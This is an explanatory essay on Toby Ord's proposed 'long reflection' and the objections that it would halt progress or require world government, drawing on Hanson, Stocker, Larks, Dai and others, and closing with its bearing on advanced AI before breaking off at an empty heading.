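# Toby Ord's long reflection and the charge that it would halt ordinary life and progress

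## What the long reflection is and why it sounds like a halt

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, having made itself safe from destruction, would work out what kind of future it wants before committing to one. The philosopher William MacAskill described the idea in interviews in 2018. The best-known version is in *The Precipice* (2020) by his Oxford colleague Toby Ord, who makes it the middle stage of a long-term strategy for humanity. Both men helped to start effective altruism, a movement that asks how people can do the most good with the resources they have, and much of the debate about the long reflection has taken place in and around that movement.

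*The Precipice* is mainly about danger. Ord begins with how much time humanity may have left. Humanity is about 200,000 years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. In his terms, a risk is existential if it "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition that the forum post *What is existential security* quotes. An existential catastrophe is that destruction itself. It could be extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent dystopia, as the book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains.

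Ord defines "potential" as the set of all futures that humanity could ever create, together with the value of the best of them (interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). On this definition, potential can only shrink. Industry, for example, lets a society do new things in the next ten years, but the futures it leads to were always within humanity's eventual reach.

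This is why lock-in matters so much to Ord. A lock-in is an event that makes some feature of the future impossible or extremely difficult to change. In Ord's example, a small group lives well while oppressing everyone else, and uses surveillance, lie detection or genetic engineering to make its rule permanent. This would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived, because the lock-in itself rules out better futures. If a civilisation follows a bad path for millions of years but could turn back at any time, Ord calls that a failure to achieve our potential, not an existential catastrophe.

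### Three stages

Ord's strategy is for humanity to reach existential security, then carry out the long reflection, and then fulfil its potential. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he compared this sequence to looking after a building, where you first put out the fires and install alarms and sprinklers, then decide how best to use the resources, and then use them.

Existential security is "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Getting there means dealing with the most pressing dangers and building norms and institutions that will catch later ones early. Ord thinks zero risk is impossible, but he wants risk to keep falling rather than level off at a low rate. His figures, reproduced in *What is existential security*, show why. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If each century's risk were a tenth smaller than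 the last (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90%.

With security in place, the reflection can begin. It aims for a final answer about which future would be best. Ord allows that there may be no single true answer. If ethics turns out to depend on what people happen to want, he told Wiblin and colleagues, the goal becomes the best compromise anyone can reach. He still thinks the discussion should track the truth and arrive at a consensus that people a thousand years later would also accept. The third stage puts the answer into practice. Ord says little about what that stage would contain, partly because he wants to leave that to later generations and partly because he does not want arguments over his picture of paradise to distract from the risks.

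Ord thinks only the first of these stages is urgent. "This is the task of our time. The rest can wait," he writes. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disagrees in part, because some philosophical questions affect which risks people should reduce now. For example, some philosophers hold that creating happy people is not in itself good, while creating miserable people is bad. Someone with that view would put preventing a permanent dystopia well ahead of preventing extinction. But Ord accepts, in a passage from his book quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), that a few ethical questions may be even more urgent than security, and he says people should explore these alongside the work on risk. He and the reviewer therefore disagree about how much thinking has to come early. The reviewer does not object to postponing the largest choices.

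### How long, and what people would be doing

Proposed lengths for the long reflection vary widely. Ord guesses "centuries (or more)" and takes the Renaissance as his model, when intellectual projects in many fields ran over several centuries. He would accept a longer wait for plans such as settling other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach. He adds that life and progress in most areas would continue in the meantime. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI research agenda version 2.1*, a list of open questions from an Oxford research centre, suggests "perhaps tens of thousands of years".

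MacAskill's figures are the largest. In January 2018, he proposed 10,000 years in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Later that year, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, he said "perhaps it's a period of a million years or something". He offered both figures loosely, in conversation, to make the point that even a very long delay is short compared with the future that follows it.

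The picture of a stopped world also comes from the January interview. MacAskill described a civilisation with existential risk near zero and far greater technology than today's, which would spend tens of thousands of years choosing to "not really do anything with respect to moving to the stars" and would not try to build society in any one particular way. It would "just" pursue a research project on what is of value, with maybe 10 billion people debating the matter for 10,000 years. In the later interview with the Future of Life Institute, he explained that ten billion was his round number for everyone alive. Taken literally, this means that all of humanity joins the debate and nobody leaves for the stars. Wiblin joked that humanity would "turn over entire planets to academic philosophy". MacAskill granted that this sounded self-serving from a moral philosopher, but defended the conclusion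 anyway.

The Global Priorities Institute similarly says that "human civilisation" as a whole "dedicates itself" to the question. Readers took such phrases literally. In July 2020, a commenter named Sanjay asked under MichaelA's collection on the Effective Altruism Forum how everyone could be made to take part, given that many people have no interest in or talent for moral philosophy. Sanjay also asked what would stop individuals from acting on their own in the meantime, and could think only of a totalitarian world government, though he assumed nobody intended one. MichaelA replied that neither he nor Ord thought everyone should work on these questions. He suggested that MacAskill might have meant 10 billion suitable people out of a larger population, or might have been counting those who contribute indirectly by keeping the economy going, though MacAskill said neither in 2018.

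### Why anyone would want to wait

MacAskill favours a long reflection because people have made serious moral errors in the past. Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery, and Kant ranked the races by moral worth. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to have escaped mistakes on that scale, and a civilisation that spread to the stars now would carry its mistakes along. So he wants people to settle as little as possible in advance and to begin with improvements that nearly every moral view would welcome, such as better understanding of the world, more empathy and more cooperation.

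Economists have a related concept called option value, which is the value of postponing an irreversible choice when better information is on the way. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda raises a difficulty with applying this across generations. People who postpone a choice leave it to successors, whose values may differ from their own.

These benefits have to be weighed against the value lost through delay. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, cite an estimate that the Earth could remain habitable for humans for another billion years. If, purely for illustration, the future lasts exactly that long and value accrues evenly throughout it, a delay of 1,000 years loses one part in a million of the total. This overstates the loss, because it treats those thousand years as worthless even though people would be living their lives in them. On the same assumptions,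 a thousand years of thought would make up for the delay if it made the rest of the future better by one part in a million. The result would change if the best opportunities came early and did not return.

MacAskill made the point by comparing the long reflection to choosing a career, which surely deserves at least a few minutes' thought. His scale was loose, because 10,000 years of a billion-year future correspond to about seven hours of an eighty-year life, and a million years to about a month.

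Risk during the delay matters much more. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is r, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. At 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5%. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 9.5%, nearly a hundred thousand times the loss from the delay itself. The table shows the results for other lengths of delay.

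| Length of the wait | Share of a billion-year future | Chance of catastrophe at 0.01% a year | Yearly risk that keeps the total near 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 0.00005% | 4.9% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1,000 years | 0.0001% | 9.5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% | 63% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | almost certain | 1 in 100 million |

Ord's estimate of the actual risk in 2020 was far higher than 0.01% a year. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. Advanced AI accounts for most of that, at one in ten, followed by engineered pandemics at one in thirty, while nuclear war and climate change each contribute about one in a thousand. If the risk were one in six every century, humanity would have only about a 16% chance, or (5/6)¹⁰, of avoiding such a catastrophe for a thousand years. Ord does not expect the risk to stay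 that high. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the present dangerous period can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or not survive.

The one-in-six figure is a judgement based on little hard evidence, and the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that a more sceptical method might yield one in a thousand. The conclusion is nearly the same with either figure. At one in a thousand per century, the chance of catastrophe over ten centuries is still 1%, which makes the expected loss ten thousand times the loss from the delay.

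These sums should count only the risk that waiting adds, because the coming centuries will bring dangers whether or not anyone spends them reflecting. If acting at once would have removed the danger entirely, a thousand-year reflection would have to make the future about 10.5% better to be worth it at a risk of 0.01% a year, and more than six times as good at a risk of one in six per century. If acting at once would have removed none of the danger, the risk is no argument against waiting. In either case, a society that means to reflect for a thousand years has to be safe enough to last that long, so Ord puts security first.

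Security in this sense has to cover more than survival. In a 2018 essay that MichaelA excerpts, Lukas Gloor objected to the idea that people can just prevent extinction and trust wiser descendants to settle the rest. Gloor argued that if careful and compassionate people end up in charge, most of the terrible futures have already been avoided, so the futures to worry about are those in which things go wrong by accident and such people never get control. This is a strong objection to preventing extinction alone, but a weaker one to Ord's first stage, which also aims to rule out a permanent dystopia.

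Critics call the proposal as a whole utopian because it would need a degree of safety, patience and agreement that no society has ever shown. Its own supporters have come close to saying the same. MacAskill described it as an "indirect" utopia in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill*, and told the Future of Life Institute that events were very unlikely to unfold this way. Ord conceded to Wiblin and colleagues that present-day political debate falls well short of what the reflection would require. Critics also argue that the proposal would lead to stagnation, because a civilisation that held back its largest ambitions for centuries or millennia would stop growing, competing and discovering. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* (Larks, 2022) compares it to Japan's centuries of seclusion from the world, which produced no great advance as far as Larks knows.

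## Ord's answer that only large irreversible choices must wait

Ord briefly answers the charge of stagnation in an endnote to the seventh chapter of *The Precipice*. He writes that "life and progress in most areas would not be put on hold", even if the reflection took centuries. He asks people to postpone only "major irreversible changes to our future", meaning changes that commit humanity to one vision of it. Medicine, business, ordinary politics and most of science would carry on.

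Ord published this answer in March 2020, before the best-known criticisms, so he was anticipating an objection rather than replying to a named critic. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes the phrase "centuries (or more)" from Ord's book. In *The long reflection as the great stagnation* (2022), Larks draws mainly on a later book by MacAskill and allows that a stronger version of the idea might escape the criticism. Some readers may have missed Ord's remark. He has said that endnotes and appendices make up 49% of his book, while the main text gives a streamlined version of the arguments.

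The best case for Ord's position starts from how people normally learn. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the blog of the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord said that humanity has done very well by trial and error, in which people see that something has failed, work out why, and find the will to change it. This method breaks down for an existential catastrophe, because nobody gets a second attempt. This suggests drawing the line at choices that cannot be reversed. A city can repeal a bad housing policy, and other cities can learn from the failure, so it has no reason to wait for moral philosophers. A civilisation that sends out settlers it cannot call back has no such remedy. Very few choices made in a year, or even in a century, bind the whole species for good, so delaying only those would leave most of life unaffected.

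Ord models the long reflection on the Renaissance, when most people farmed, traded and took no part in the great intellectual projects. He told Fitch that many people would have "other projects to pursue" during the reflection, which would be a public conversation for anyone who wished to join.

The comparison with the Renaissance has problems, though. The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) asks whether humanity ever decided to have a Renaissance, or whether a band of artists and philosophers made it happen. If only a small group reflects, daily life can easily continue, but the group will find it harder to claim that humanity chose the result. The Renaissance was also not a time of restraint. Europeans reached the Americas during it, and the diseases they carried may have killed as much as 90% of the population there, a figure Wiblin and colleagues take from Ord's book. The period shows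 that a society can think for centuries without coming to a halt, but it is not evidence that a society can also hold back from irreversible acts while it does so.

### How sure is sure enough

Ord would allow some bold steps before the reflection is over. Before any action that "could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of our future trajectory", he writes, humanity should be "sufficiently confident" about the "broad shape" of its goal. Other actions could go ahead without meeting this condition. An action that might lock in some large feature of the future would wait until humanity knew enough about its general aim to see that the action served it. People could therefore take some large steps early in the reflection and leave others for much later.

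Ord gives no figure for "sufficiently confident", but a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Let p be the chance that a step is right, L the share of the future's value lost if it is wrong, q the chance that waiting would expose the mistake, and c the cost of waiting, also as a share of the future's value. Waiting is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × q × L > c

Suppose that a mistake would reduce the future's value by a tenth and that waiting has a one-in-ten chance of exposing it. For a thousand-year wait, c is about one part in a million, as before. Humanity should then act at once only if it is more than 99.99% sure that it is choosing correctly. If the wait also adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of existential catastrophe, the threshold falls to about 90%. So in the safe world Ord imagines, "sufficiently confident" could mean almost certain, and the largest steps might have to wait until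 the reflection was nearly complete.

People can disagree deeply even about the "broad shape" of a good future. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives an example in *For A Deep Reflection* (2026). Totalism values a population by adding up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories instead add up how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. If a trillion people each have one unit of welfare and the threshold is two, totalism values the population at plus one trillion and the critical-level theory values it at minus one trillion. Two people could agree that the future should be full of happy lives and still disagree about whether this future would be wonderful or terrible.

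Ord also suggests that humanity might adopt "the guiding principle of minimising lock-in" and so keep its options open. But he notes in an endnote that some options destroy others, the clearest example being deliberately causing human extinction. Closing off that option would leave more open overall, so one might conclude that humanity should lock in only the minimising of lock-in.

Ord calls this principle elegant and reasonable but thinks people could improve on it. They could delay their own ability to choose such options, or require a large supermajority, as constitutions and binding agreements often do. These measures would guard against accidental extinction while leaving room for the unlikely discovery that extinction was for the best, which an outright ban would not.

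A delay gives people time to find a mistake, and a supermajority requirement stops a narrow or temporary majority from acting alone. If each generation had an independent one-in-ten chance of approving a particular mistaken plan, requiring three generations in a row to approve it would reduce the chance to one in a thousand. The protection would be weaker in practice because real generations inherit one another's beliefs. The same rules also let a minority block good changes.

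The two principles can conflict. Once humanity is confident enough, the confidence rule permits it to lock something in, but the principle of minimising lock-in still favours leaving the matter open. Ord says only that humanity "might" adopt the principle of minimising lock-in. The two fit together best if humanity uses the confidence rule to decide whether to take a step, and then favours the least binding way of taking it.

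### Five illustrations

A new vaccine clearly would not have to wait. People can stop using it or change its formula, and using it commits nobody to a particular vision of the future. Some of its effects, such as the lives it saves, will be permanent, but the same is true of almost everything people do. If the vaccine eradicated a disease, that would be irreversible, but people of nearly every moral view would welcome that, so humanity could already be confident enough to go ahead.

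A national constitution with an amendment clause is nearly as easy a case. Ord cites constitutions as examples of commitments that are very hard to overturn but still possible to change. He does not say how hard a commitment can be to change before it must wait. In the United States, thirteen of the fifty states can block an amendment, and a higher bar could make change impossible in practice. This matters less for a single country, because other countries can choose differently.

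A world order that nobody can amend clearly fails the test. Ord's example is an oppressive regime, but the test would also exclude a kind and popular one, because its founders might be wrong and would have left no way to correct their mistake. Such an order could pass only if humanity had become extremely confident in it, and even then the aim of minimising lock-in would count against it.

Settling other galaxies clearly has to wait, but the early steps towards it are harder to judge. According to *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a forum reply to a critic, supporters of the long reflection would delay "substantial" space settlement until afterwards. A research station on Mars would probably not count as substantial, since its crew could come home. A fleet bound for another star might count, because its passengers' descendants could go on to settle further worlds without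 asking anyone. Ord suggested to Fitch that the best plan might be to settle millions of worlds, start them off in different ways and let them decide for themselves. That would itself be an enormous irreversible choice, even though it sounds like a way of keeping options open.

The least clear case is heritable genetic enhancement, which means improving human abilities by changing genes that people pass on to their children. The same forum reply says that supporters would postpone "transhumanist enhancement", the use of technology to take people beyond present human limits. Ord told Fitch that the reflection would have to consider whether all humans should share certain qualities or be free to change in different directions. One couple who edit a gene in one embryo don't settle that question for the species. But if hundreds of millions of couples did the same, the gradual drift could change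 humanity irreversibly, even though no couple had taken a step large enough for the rule to forbid. Enhancement might also affect the reflection itself by changing how people reason about morality. Ord's wording does not specify where in this process people would have to stop.

Ord has since suggested how such restraint might work without policing. In July 2026, while arguing for moral norms against reckless AI research, he told Wiblin that intellectuals in the decades around 1900 widely expected people to redesign future generations once they knew how. He said those intellectuals would be bewildered to learn that people gained the ability and did not use it. He attributes this restraint to a change in moral attitudes rather than to laboratory inspections.

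The example is encouraging, but the record is short and has at least one exception. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, so norms have had help from the law. To protect a long reflection, they would also have to hold for centuries against much stronger temptations.

### The charge of utopianism

Critics in this debate use the word "utopian" in two senses. The first appears in journalists' complaint that longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, indulges the "techno-utopian fantasies" of its wealthy donors. Crary (2023) considers this complaint correct but badly incomplete. It has little force against the long reflection, since donors who dream of enhanced humans in space would have to wait for both the enhancement and the move into space. The second, more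 serious charge is that people would never behave as well as the proposal needs them to.

Two of Ord's interviewers raised this in March 2020, the month the book came out. Arden Koehler said the long reflection sounded in the book like "sitting around and doing moral philosophy", and asked whether it would really look more like politics, with all the tribalism of present public debate. Ord replied that he described his three stages from what he calls the perspective of humanity. They set out what all generations would do if they could act together as a single agent. He called this simple means-ends reasoning and said that what would happen in practice was a separate and serious question. He expected "fights" along the way, and he did not think people should always take the perspective of humanity, because the divisions between people can matter a great deal.

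*For A Deep Reflection* similarly reports that Ord has said he did not intend the long reflection as "a super exact proposal". The essay adds that freezing progress for 1,000 years is not tenable, but it is unclear whether this is Ord's view or the blogger's. Bentham's Bulldog cites no statement by Ord, so the essay is the only source for his explanation. Even if the report is accurate, Ord would not be retreating from his earlier position, since he had already written in 2020 that most progress would continue.

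Ord's reply to Koehler concedes a good deal. If the three stages describe an ideal, critics cannot refute them by pointing out that real people quarrel. But a plan that is good for a united group can be bad for a divided one. If every country holds back from settling space, the choice stays open, but a country that holds back while the others go ahead loses both the choice and its influence over the result. Ord's rule about particular actions withstands this objection better than the three-stage plan, because a parliament or a treaty conference can ask whether a proposed step is reversible even in a badly divided world. But its answer would be of little use if others could take the step regardless.

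Robert Wiblin then asked what was most likely to prevent a reasonable reflection, and suggested market competition or values too different for people ever to agree. "Both those things," Ord said. His fallback for differing values was compromise, or what his book calls "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives". An endnote, which *Reading List Preview* summarises, considers a deal in which rival worldviews divide the galaxies between them.

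Such a deal could work well if each side cared mainly about its own share. It would work badly between the totalist and the critical-level theorist, because the totalist would fill its galaxies with lives that the other thought should never have existed. The parties would also need a way to decide each side's share. Ord does not want a truce that merely reflects who holds power at the time, but he gives no other method for setting the shares.

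Ord said less about competition. He observed that moral philosophers, authors and other public intellectuals already discuss ideal futures, and that nobody is yet fighting fiercely over them. He hoped this would last long enough for people to think carefully, but he accepted that the fighting might start once they realised they could put their ideas into practice. If so, anything people had agreed by then would have to withstand the pressure to act first.

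## Why critics still expect world government and stagnation

Ord's answer depends on people being able to tell the few large irreversible choices from all the others. Robin Hanson doubts they can, because he thinks irreversible change is common and comes mostly from small choices. He argues that people's choices tend to move together across places and over time. Within a few decades, they can add up to changes so broad and deep that they would be extremely hard to undo, even where it is possible in principle.

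Hanson gives no example, but the car is a good one. Households bought cars, shops moved to where drivers could park, councils widened roads, and within two generations much of the United States was hard to live in without a car. In this kind of gradual drift, many small choices produce a result that no one chose as a whole and that has become too hard to reverse.

Preventing all such change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson says it "really would deserve the name 'world government'". He also thinks people living under it would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and that many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and it might last forever.

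In a passage of his book that Hanson quotes, Ord warns that a politically uniform world with a single point of control could raise existential risk, by leading to global totalitarianism or locking in bad values. He would prefer "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone.

Ord answered Hanson by name in 2026, in the discussion below a post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions. The post, *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026), proposed a related idea under a new name. Ord wrote that Hanson was attacking a "straw man", a ban on all new technologies and choices until someone proves them safe or the whole reflection ends. He said that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed that, and that they had in mind "radical technologies and choices", such as humanity's spread through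 the galaxy or the building of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Even these could go ahead before the reflection ended, once people had found that the risk was low or had worked out a safer version.

Ord's complaint is partly fair. Hanson describes a society that allows only the changes needed to support philosophical discussion, and Ord does not call for that in any of the passages Hanson quotes. But Hanson's point about drift does not depend on this description.

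### Narrow rules and broad rules

In 2020 Ord himself distinguished a sharp lock-in from a slow "trickle" of lost potential. A rule about bold actions suits a sharp lock-in because someone can refuse at a particular moment, but a slow loss may have no such moment. For example, if 1% of the people who hold some value give it up each year and nobody new adopts it, fewer than 5% of the original number will still hold it after 300 years, without there having been a decision in any single year that someone could have postponed.

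This leaves Ord with a dilemma. If the rule covers only bold single actions, drift could settle much of the future before the debate ends, without anyone having examined the result. If it also covers drift, someone has to supervise what people buy, build and teach their children, and Hanson's objection about world government applies again.

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Hanson's essay, one commenter suggested that the long reflection could permit many changes that are extremely hard to reverse and prevent only those that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson replied that reversibility depends on how much cost and coordination one is willing to allow. With enough of both, he wrote, it is not clear that any choice is irreversible "besides total extinction".

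Launching a probe at almost the speed of light is at least one more irreversible act. Nothing sent later could overtake it, and because the universe is expanding, some probes would eventually pass beyond the reach of any signal from Earth. Whoever launched a probe that could build copies of itself might claim whole galaxies for their own values. So even the narrowest rule would forbid such launches as well as causing extinction, and enforcing it would not require supervising households.

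It would still be demanding. Suppose 1,000 groups can launch such a probe and humanity wants to keep the chance of any launch below 10% over 1,000 years. Each group's annual chance of launching would then have to stay below about one in ten million. The number of capable groups would probably grow as technology became cheaper, so Ord's "bare minimum" of constraints might have to expand over time.

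The narrow rule does not restrict drift, which matters more for some kinds of drift than others. A cost that looks enormous to one generation can be modest over a thousand years, during which people will rebuild most cities several times anyway. Drift in values is more worrying, because people who have come to prefer the new state of affairs will not want to reverse it, even if they easily could. Some physical losses may also be permanent. Another participant in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction* expected that even the best possible technology could not undo the loss of biodiversity.

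Ord told Dai that he expects the traps to move slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. This is his best reply on drift, but people can see a slow danger coming and still fail to agree on stopping it. Global emissions, for example, kept rising for decades after scientists warned governments about climate change.

Hanson also concedes that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" to think about especially important actions. That is close to what Ord says he wants, but Ord would like the reflection to last for thousands of years if possible.

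Hanson's worry that the waiting might never end applies even to a narrow rule. The large supermajority that Ord suggests as a protection against rash choices would also make the waiting harder to end. A year before Hanson, Stocker (2020) asked in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* why people who could carry on a shared philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. One of the forum's commenters doubted that a static world would feel so strange, since most of human history was static compared with the time since the Industrial Revolution. If the commenter is right, a long reflection would be easier to sustain than Hanson thinks, and also harder to end.

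One remedy would be to let the restraint lapse unless each century renewed it. But if each renewal had a 90% chance of passing, the restraint would have only about a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years, which is weak protection. Any rule strong enough to last carries some of the danger that Hanson describes.

### Whether security can come first

Ord's plan is to achieve safety first and reflect afterwards, but Felix Stocker doubts that the two stages can be separated. In the extracts that Hanson reproduces, Stocker asks whether anyone could eliminate existential risk "without taking any momentous and irreversible decisions". He expects the task to require radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or a single dominant power. He also expects that many people would have to give up short-term gains, and that authoritarian institutions would have to stop them from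 acting in their own rational self-interest.

Ord's description of security partly supports Stocker. He says it requires institutions that can act decisively, often with swift coordination among many or all nations. To keep risk low for a thousand years, these institutions would have to be powerful and durable. People would therefore have to design some of the most consequential institutions in history before the long reflection began.

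A reader who had just started Ord's book suggested on the forum that the drive for safety might lock in extreme norms of caution and stifle free thought. This could happen without tyranny, and the resulting society could survive for a very long time while being bad at reflecting.

In his endnotes, Ord admits "an interesting tension" between securing humanity's future and keeping its options open. He answers that a small amount of deliberate lock-in can prevent a much larger amount. He also looks for a form of commitment that humanity could later undo. Humanity could bind itself absolutely, for example by setting a strict budget for total risk across all future centuries, or it could make a less binding commitment, modeled on the constitutions he cites.

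A rough calculation shows how much lock-in this argument could justify. Suppose the chance of catastrophe this century is one in six, as Ord estimates, and a binding commitment would halve it. Counting only this century's risk, the commitment would be worth making if it reduced the value of the surviving future by less than about 9%. If the risk were one in a thousand, that limit would fall to about 0.05%. People who think the present is very dangerous can therefore accept much more restrictive institutions than people who do not.

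The content of the commitment matters as much as its size. Hardly anyone's idea of a good future requires building new plague germs, so a ban on them would rule out little, but a permanent agency with the right to inspect every laboratory could become a power in its own right. Commitments made in an emergency also tend to preserve the balance of power at the time. In 1945 the victors of the Second World War gave five countries permanent seats and a veto on the United Nations Security Council. All five must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter, and they still have their vetoes. Ord lists changes to the Security Council among the reforms that might make humanity safer, which suggests how hard it can be to repair such an arrangement later.

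Dai goes further than Stocker and reverses Ord's order. Dai thinks humans are currently too flawed to be safe. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, they overrate their own competence, and much of their morality is a contest for status. Even if humanity removed every other danger, it might reason its way to a terrible conclusion, or stop reflecting too early out of shared overconfidence. Dai therefore thinks humanity can become secure only once most of these flaws are corrected.

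Ord replied that his order is still roughly right, but he conceded that removing all the traps first and reflecting second is "a simplification". He also said he would be cautious about giving the reflection a formal structure, because philosophy has made progress for three thousand years without one and a formal process might make getting stuck more likely.

Stocker's objection therefore defeats a plan that strictly puts safety before reflection, which Ord no longer defends, if he ever did. It is weaker against a plan in which the early safety measures are few and open to amendment, and reflection starts while people are still building them. The debate could then be as informal as Ord likes, but the constraints protecting it would have to be formal, because somebody would have to enforce them.

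### Whether good thinking needs growth

Stocker also doubted that anyone could solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum". Larks, who compared the long reflection to Japan's centuries of seclusion, developed a similar doubt into a full argument in 2022. He was criticizing MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, published that year, which gives more detail than Ord does about how a reflecting world might work.

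MacAskill wants a stable world, safe from calamity, in which many cultures try different ways of living. Fairly free migration would give some evidence about which societies are better to live in. Norms would discourage lying and brainwashing, above all by people in political office. International rules might stop any one country from becoming so populous that it could dominate the rest. MacAskill does not want societies to win out merely because they have more children or faster economic growth, since neither shows that a society is morally better. He would spend many centuries on this process before anyone settled other star systems.

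Larks fears that people in this world would gradually become worse at thinking. Some ideas spread because they help their holders to survive, trade or fight, and others because they are fun to believe, signal something attractive about the believer or make life unpleasant for doubters. People who misunderstand the world do badly in war and commerce, which favours useful ideas. Larks argues that without those pressures, the other kind will dominate. Larks sees this already in universities, where careers depend on the opinion of colleagues, and less in firms, which lose money when they are wrong. Moreover, without growth, one person's gain is another's loss, so people put their effort into politics and use moral arguments to claim a larger share.

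Larks does not think MacAskill's safeguards would prevent this. Migration stops providing evidence once a country reaches its population limit, and the most attractive countries might reach it first. The United States, which is already very powerful, might have to close its borders at the start. MacAskill compares the limit to antitrust law, but Larks points out that antitrust law forbids unfair ways of gaining a monopoly, not monopoly itself. People can also mislead themselves and others without breaking the norm against lying, for instance by rerunning an analysis until it gives the answer they wanted.

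The argument is stronger on factual errors than on moral ones. A firm that misjudges the strength of steel will soon find out, but the Atlantic slave trade made its investors money for centuries, and competition among traders did not show them that it was wrong. Larks anticipates this objection and replies that engineering and trade teach people to follow an argument and welcome a better one, and that these habits benefit philosophy. That is plausible, but it only requires many people to keep doing practical work, not to settle other galaxies.

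Larks also grants that MacAskill may not intend to forbid growth, but reads him harshly because future generations might do the same. In Ord's version, most progress would continue. In his exchange with Dai, he counted scientific research as part of the reflection because people need to know what is possible before they choose. Firms could still fail and experiments could still go wrong, so much of the contact with reality that Larks values would remain.

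Even if the long reflection permits economic growth, that growth may not be able to continue for centuries. An economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about 20,000 times larger in 500 years and about 400 million times larger in 1,000. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If that also grew by 2% a year, it would equal all the sunlight that strikes the Earth after about 460 years, and the entire output of the Sun after about 1,550.

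A rule that kept people on Earth would therefore start to limit growth within five centuries, while one that let them use the rest of the solar system but not settle other stars might not limit growth for fifteen centuries. Ord's answer to Larks thus depends on how much of nearby space stays open during the reflection, which he has not specified.

The same arithmetic counts against Larks, who wants reflection to run alongside expansion. Settlers cannot travel faster than light, so the volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while an economy growing at 2% a year doubles every 35 years. Even at that limit, the resources of other stars would sustain 2% growth for less than another thousand years, so any civilisation that lasts much longer will have to learn to think well without such growth.

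Resource use need not grow as fast as the economy. Better medicines, designs and music can make people richer without using more energy, although it is hard to picture an economy 400 million times as valuable as today's running on the same amount of energy. Growth could also be slower. At 0.2% a year, output would grow only about sevenfold in a thousand years. Europe's economy probably grew at well under 1% a year during the Renaissance, so a lively intellectual culture does not seem to need growth at the modern rate.

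### What they really disagree about

On the forum, one commenter argued that Hanson's disagreement with the long reflection was about values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a hypothetical economy run by "ems", software copies of human brains that work very long hours and multiply quickly. The commenter thought such a world would contain very little of what people now care about, and that Hanson did not mind. Hanson replied that he does have values, and that an em world would probably contain more of what he values than the present one.

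Another commenter tried to work out how Hanson ranked possible futures. Hanson said he preferred an unconstrained age of ems to a long reflection that never ended. The commenter asked about a century-long reflection that led people to limit the ems. Hanson was not confident that the limits would improve that age or the ages after it. When the commenter asked him to assume that the limits would prevent bad outcomes, he answered that they would also have to produce more good ones.

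Hanson doubts that deliberate choice would do better than unguided change, even if humanity could carry out the reflection without a world government. Larks is unsure whether moral progress is possible and, if it isn't, would prefer that humanity at least make material progress. Ord is more hopeful because moral thought has come so far in three thousand years, often in very hard conditions and with few people free to take part. He believes that humanity should reach the answer if it removes the traps and allows enough time. That belief can justify a good deal of restraint, but someone who doesn't share it has little reason to delay even the few choices that Ord wants to put off.

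## What the dispute means for decisions about advanced AI

In March 2020, two readers on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Ord how his proposal could fit with advanced AI. One thought that avoiding an AI disaster might force people into choices that would be hard to reverse, so they would need some idea of what to value before the reflection began. The other wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. This reader argued that an AGI that did what people wanted would speed up any remaining reflection, which would not take long, so people would have to do most of their thinking about values before anyone built it.

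Ord addressed neither point in the answers he recorded for the forum, and readers remembered the proposal in opposite ways. A commenter in the forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thought the reflection had little to do with AGI, which humanity would have dealt with, well or badly, within a century or two. Dai thought the reflection came before superintelligence, and asked Ord about it in 2026. Ord replied under *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he had pictured the reflection as coming first and believed MacAskill had too. He wrote that humanity does not have to run the risk of building superintelligence, and that in "an ideally managed world" people would develop narrower and safer tools to help them think, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica.

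Ord's answer leaves very little time for the reflection. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Centuries of reflection could come before superintelligence only if people stopped developing such AI or slowed its development enormously. Several writers associated with the idea of a long reflection, including MacAskill, have instead adapted the idea to advanced AI.

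### Centuries of thought in a few years

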